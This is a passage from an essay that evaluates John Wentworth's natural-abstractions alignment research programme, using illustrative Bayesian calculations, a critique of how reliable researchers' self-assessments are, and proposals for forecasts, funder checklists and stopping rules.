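Researchers can test the second reader's view. If one new piece of theory explains several of the problems on the 2025 list, such as representation, high-level laws and sampling, a general theory becomes more plausible. If each problem needs its own theory, and each solution reveals more problems just as large, the comparison with an economy will look right.

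### An illustrative calculation

Bayes' theorem, applied here to invented numbers, shows how much these judgements matter. Suppose that in 2021 someone considered the three explanations equally likely. By December 2026, they have seen clear improvement in the theory and no practical success.

The missing tool and the missing predictions count as one piece of evidence here, because researchers without a tool can hardly test predictions about what it would find. Counting them separately would exaggerate the case against the programme.

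For each explanation, the updated probability is proportional to

starting probability × chance of better theory × chance of no practical success.

This treats the two pieces of evidence as independent once the explanation is fixed.

| Explanation | Start | Chance of better theory | Chance of no practical success | Product of the chances | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary uncertainty | 33% | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 14% |
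| Intractability | 33% | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 32% |
| Healthy deconfusion | 33% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 54% |

With these numbers, the probability of intractability barely changes, because the good theory offsets the lack of practical success. The probability of ordinary uncertainty falls the most, since a planned route that was merely slow should probably have led to something usable within five years.

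The next table changes one judgement at a time.

| Change | Ordinary uncertainty | Intractability | Healthy deconfusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 32% | 54% |
| Better theory if the problem is intractable: 0.25 → 0.75 | 9% | 59% | 33% |
| No practical success under deconfusion: 0.50 → 0.25 | 20% | 44% | 37% |
| Better theory under ordinary uncertainty: 0.50 → 0.80 | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| No practical success if the problem is intractable: 0.90 → 1 | 14% | 34% | 52% |

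The answer depends mostly on how likely an intractable programme would be to produce theory this good. If that probability is above about 0.42, intractability becomes the most likely explanation. Tripling the probability has the same effect as starting with a 60% belief in intractability and 20% in each of the other two explanations.

Two facts support a fairly high value. MIRI's researchers published new mathematical models of agents in the same year that they gave up on their main project. The central theorem about natural latents can be proved in a few lines, and it would be true even if no real network contained a natural latent. On the other hand, Wentworth and Lorell extended the theory to finite systems, which critics had specifically asked for, and researchers who were just collecting easy theorems might not have managed that. A middle value of 0.5 gives 11% for ordinary uncertainty,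 49% for intractability and 41% for deconfusion.

A serious attempt to recover known abstractions from a trained network would change these figures more than another theorem would. Suppose such an attempt has a 50% chance of success if the thermometer is reachable and a 5% chance if it isn't. In the middling case, a success would cut the probability of intractability from 49% to 9%, while a failure would raise it to 64%.

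## How far outsiders can rely on self-assessments

Most of what outsiders know about this programme's progress comes from Wentworth's yearly reports. He makes the forecasts, does much of the work and judges how well it went. The reports are still useful evidence, but some kinds of statement in them are much more trustworthy than others.

### Admitted failures

An author has little reason to invent a failure, so Wentworth's admissions are the most reliable part of the reports. In the 2022 update to *The Plan*, he reported the missing algorithms and the failed Game of Life experiments, and he called his habit of accepting nearly every conference invitation a mistake. Two years later, he called the image editor a mistake too and lowered his odds of a good outcome. He also privately told the outside reviewers who wrote *Natural Abstractions* that his proof sketch for one theorem about redundant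 information was incorrect and that the theorem itself might be false.

He and Lorell were equally open about the false lemma that Gillen and Harwood found in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* in October 2025. They posted numbered updates under the article as they worked. In one they confirmed the problem, and in another they reported that Lorell had refuted the most general version of their own proposed repair.

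Researchers can also be too pessimistic when they admit flaws. Wentworth and Lorell put the chance that the flaw was fatal to much of their theory above 80%. One of the two outsiders expected a fix, because his searches had always found a deterministic latent with at most about twice the error of the stochastic one. Lorell's 2026 proof of the conjecture supports the outsider's view. If the proof means the flaw wasn't fatal, Wentworth and Lorell's forecast has a Brier score above 0.64.

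The next yearly report, the 2025 update to *The Plan*, doesn't mention the error. Someone who read only that report would have missed the year's most serious known setback. The original conjecture was still unproved at the time.

The most useful self-criticism is the 2022 warning that when theory runs ahead of practice, it can mean the theory no longer matches reality. Wentworth said he wasn't too worried yet, but he didn't say what would worry him. By December 2024 the gap between theory and practice had grown, with several new theoretical results and no working application.

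Wentworth didn't return to the warning in that year's report, but a reader quoted it back to him. The reader thought much of the difficulty would lie in getting good results on deep learning, and that more theory in other settings wouldn't help much. Wentworth replied that he worried more about the opposite mistake of learning facts about today's networks that won't hold or won't matter for future ones. That concern is reasonable, but his reply doesn't explain how he would notice if his original warning came true. He could have made the warning testable by setting a threshold, such as two failed applications in a row.

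### Comparisons with expectations nobody recorded

In December 2022, Wentworth wrote that theory had progressed "considerably faster than expected". He had published no estimate of how much theory to expect that year, so nobody else can check this. Three months later, he told one of the outside reviewers that extending the theory to finite systems had been harder than he expected. Both statements could be true, since some parts of the theory may have gone better than expected and others worse. Without a list of the parts and a date for each, an outsider can't tell whether progress was faster than expected overall.

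The same problem affects his private eight-year estimate, which he revealed only when progress seemed to match it. Suppose a researcher privately makes five estimates, and each has a 30% chance of looking right a year later. If they are independent, the chance that at least one looks right is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%.

A researcher who makes many private forecasts and reveals only the successful ones will usually look impressive. Nothing suggests that Wentworth did this, but readers couldn't rule it out. His published estimate that seven years remained was easier to assess because it gave readers a date to check.

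In the 2024 discussion, the same reader asked the researcher how the difficulty of putting the theory into practice had compared with his expectations since 2022. The researcher answered that it had been "pretty on-par". This may well be accurate, because he had expected the crude approach to the image editor to fail. But the answer is hard to use as evidence of good progress, because a project that fails as expected is on par with expectations even though it doesn't produce the tool.

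He also wrote in 2024 that the results were far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. Within a year of making his forecast about the extraction algorithms, he was recalling it in weaker terms. His memory of what he expected four years earlier, which he never wrote down, is probably no more exact.

### The same result judged by two standards

In 2022, Wentworth reported that his experiment with the digit generator had worked "quite well". In 2024, he reported that the image editor had not worked well. When a reader asked about the difference, he said the results were about equally good but the standard for success had risen from moving anything in any natural way to moving one chosen thing.

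| Experiment | Any natural change | Moving one chosen thing |
|---|---|---|
| Digit generator, 2022 | Met, by his account | Not reported |
| Image editor, 2024 | Apparently met | Not met |

Raising the standard was sensible, because users of an image editor need to control particular objects. The second network was also a standard image generator, so similar success on it could be a modest advance. But he had developed natural latents between the two experiments, and the comparison shows no clear practical gain from them. Someone who read only the two yearly reports would have seen one success and one failure.

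### Results that outsiders couldn't see

Some of the progress in the yearly reports was work that Wentworth had not yet published. In 2022 this included experiments and a "satisfying" proof of the maximum-entropy form. The proof later turned out not to work. One reader of *The Plan − 2022 Update* asked which abstractions Wentworth had been looking for in the experiments and how he had tried to calculate them.

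The 2024 report also mentions results that have not been written up, including a version of the second law of thermodynamics for agents that are part of the world they act on. These results may be correct, but the failed proof is a good reason to give unpublished results almost no weight in a funding decision, however sincerely the author believes in them.

Strong wording about published results needs similar care. The reviewers disputed a claim that the core theory was 80% "nailed down", because several questions they considered central were still open. A percentage like this means little without a list of what the other 20% includes. One reviewer later called Wentworth's writing about the programme "wildly more optimistic" than his own views, and regretted that the review had not made this clearer.

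### Why a published miss shouldn't count extra

Wentworth published his deadlines, so anyone can list the ones he missed. Steven Byrnes also publishes a yearly review with a plan for the next year, and LessWrong (Curated & Popular), a podcast of readings from the forum, carried his in December 2025. Most alignment programmes have no public deadlines, so a list of known misses will mostly contain the researchers who were most open.

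To see how to correct for this, suppose half of all programmes are good and half are poor. A good programme misses its main deadline 60% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time. These numbers are invented. After a published miss, the chance that a programme is good falls from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%.

Suppose another programme has a similar private deadline and would announce a success but not a miss. If the date passes without an announcement, the programme must have missed it, so the chance that it is good is also 40%. Silence is uninformative only if the researchers would keep a success secret too. The chance then stays at 50%, but a funder has no evidence of success either.

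A funder who penalises programmes only for missing published forecasts will favour those that publish fewer, and researchers will learn to stop publishing plans. Funders can judge more fairly by comparing what each programme has produced for the time and money spent, and by asking those that publish few forecasts for their private deadlines.

### Outside checks

The best outside evidence concerns the mathematics. The review *Natural Abstractions* gave the first full proofs of the Telephone Theorem and the generalized Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, about a year and a half after Wentworth published his sketches. In a related post, Wentworth had said he would ignore some of the technical subtleties and hope for a mathematician to tidy them up, but none had done so before the review. The reviewers discussed the work with Wentworth in person, and one did his share of the review through MATS,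 where Wentworth was a mentor. Their many published disagreements with him suggest that these ties did little to soften the review.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* contains another independent check, a short alternative proof that a mediator determines a redundant variable. The author worked out the proof as an exercise while studying the 2025 paper, and used information theory where Wentworth and Lorell had used diagrams.

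Careful reading can still miss errors. Gillen and Harwood had worked through the proof of the false lemma and felt confident about every step. When a numerical example contradicted the lemma, one of them was so sure the computer was wrong that he spent a day looking for a bug. They trusted the counterexample only after recalculating it with more exact software.

AI makes some checks easier but not always better. When Lorell published his replacement for the lemma, a reader had a language model write a program to search for counterexamples. The program found none, but the reader admitted to not reading the code. Lorell's machine-checked proof of 2026 is much stronger evidence.

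All of these checks concern whether theorems follow from their assumptions. None shows that trained networks use natural latents.

Other signs of approval are weaker. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant shows that a funder found the project promising in 2021, before most of the results existed. The forum editor who featured the 2022 update found it unusually hopeful, but warned that he was not an alignment researcher and gave his own assessment little weight. A later reviewer praised Wentworth for working full-time on an approach and reflecting on it every year, which the reviewer thought the field badly lacked, but this praise doesn't help anyone judge the theory.

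Uptake by other researchers is hard to interpret. The *Natural abstractions* entry in the Shallow Review lists related work by others, including Sam Eisenstat's condensation, a theory of concepts, and a paper on causality between levels of abstraction by Scott Garrabrant and five co-authors. Being listed there doesn't mean that these researchers rely on Wentworth's results. The reviewer who regretted the mild tone of *Natural Abstractions* also thought that people were discussing the subject less than in 2023. He suggested that Wentworth was writing less about it and no longer mentoring in MATS, and that people had become more excited about newer topics. Some people may also have quietly lost faith in the theory, which is the only one of these explanations that would count against it.

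### A checklist for funders and collaborators

1. Read the discussion under each report. Wentworth's comparison of the two image experiments appears only there.
2. Whenever a researcher reports progress "faster than expected", ask for a dated note of the expectation. If there isn't one, ignore the comparison.
3. Agree on what counts as success before an experiment starts. If the standard changes later, score the old and new results by both.
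4. Ask to see unpublished results, however rough, and have a second person reproduce any that affect the decision.
5. Pay someone to look for mistakes. Nate Soares questioned Wentworth through a journey that airline trouble stretched to about 36 hours, and still couldn't pin down all his doubts about the mathematics. Few people will do that unpaid.
6. Talk to people who have stopped working on the subject. They may have become pessimistic without announcing it.
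7. Ask what the researchers would do with the next year if their main method failed tomorrow. A good answer makes it easier for them to admit that it has.

A prospective collaborator can spend a week trying to use the theory on a small problem of their own, which a funder usually can't do.

### Three forecasts for the next plan

The next yearly plan could include the three forecasts below. The researchers should replace the probabilities with their own, and each forecast should resolve to no if nobody runs the test in time.

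| Forecast | Due | Probability | Judge | Result that stops the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A published program finds the known summaries of at least two out of three simulated physical systems | 30 June 2027 | 25% | A physicist from outside alignment, who reveals the systems only after the program is public | It finds none of them. Work on this extraction method stops. |
| Natural latents predict what networks learn from a new dataset better than existing interpretability methods do, in at least four of five networks | 31 December 2027 | 20% | An interpretability researcher, who trains the networks after both sides publish their predictions | They do better in one network or none. Work that uses natural latents to interpret networks stops. |
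| Two outside teams follow the same written instructions and each correctly identify whether a network has a given concept in at least nine of ten cases | 30 June 2028 | 10% | An evaluation group, which builds the network so that it knows the answers | Both teams get six or fewer right. Work on this version of the abstraction thermometer stops. |

The first probability is slightly below 30%, the share of students who finished their theses by the date they gave as their best estimate. It is lower because Wentworth has missed all three of his dated research targets.

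The second forecast would test an idea in the 2025 paper. Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system with limited capacity to pass on information should often represent natural latents, because they are the smallest variables that connect its observations. A system that can't depend on any single input should often represent them too, because it can recover them from several. Finding shared information inside a network would be a weak test, since any network that predicts well needs some of it, so the theory's prediction has to be more accurate than a rival one. In the middling case of the earlier illustrative calculation, a serious test of this general kind has about a 28% chance of success. If there is a 70% chance that someone runs it in time, the forecast should be about 0.28 × 0.7 ≈ 20%.

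In the third forecast, a team that guessed at random would get nine or more answers right only about 1% of the time:

(10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 1.1%.

A funder shouldn't reward accurate forecasts alone, because a researcher could earn an excellent Brier score by proposing impossible tools and giving each a 1% chance of success. The probability shows how risky the work is, but the funder still has to decide whether success would be worth the risk.

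### The case against stopping rules

Strict stopping rules could have damaged this programme. If Wentworth had promised in 2021 to abandon the theory unless he had the algorithms by June 2022, he would have quit a year and a half before publishing natural latents. If he and Lorell had dropped the conjecture about deterministic latents when they thought the flaw was probably fatal, Lorell would not have proved it ten months later. Each stopping rule in the table therefore ends only one method and leaves the researchers free to try another.

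A milestone can also distort the work. In the 2023 version of *The Plan*, Wentworth uses the familiar story of a Soviet nail factory. When planners counted nails, the factory made huge numbers of useless tacks, and when they weighed the output, it made big useless lumps of metal. He argues that an approximate measure is safe if it stays approximately right everywhere. Let U(x) be the real value of a research project x and V(x) its score on the milestone, and suppose they never differ by more than ε. If x* is the most valuable project and y is the one with the highest score, then

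U(y) ≥ V(y) − ε ≥ V(x*) − ε ≥ U(x*) − 2ε.

The project with the best score is therefore worth at most 2ε less than the best project. The danger is projects that score well but are worth little, such as a program with the answers for three famous systems built in. Keeping the systems secret removes that shortcut.

This problem is more fundamental in exploratory theory, because researchers may not yet know which quantities are worth measuring. Wentworth thinks researchers have to discover the natural way to divide up a problem, and that those who choose a division too early get stuck with it. A milestone written in 2021 would probably have mentioned exponential families, which the theory later did without.

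Wentworth also argues that academic incentives lead researchers to make their work easy to defend, even when this slows their learning. One outside reviewer agreed, and admitted to adding material to his own papers for that reason. But the reviewer thought more precision would help Wentworth find the truth faster, and he warned of the opposite failure, in which people think about important problems for years without producing anything concrete enough to use.

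These objections are strongest for questions that are still vague, such as how networks represent their environment. For those, a funder could ask researchers for a short dated note each year on which questions they hope to make more precise and what would persuade them to drop an approach. The objections are much weaker for tools and experiments. Wentworth described in 2021 what a working thermometer would do, so he could accept a deadline and an outside judge without having to define success too early.
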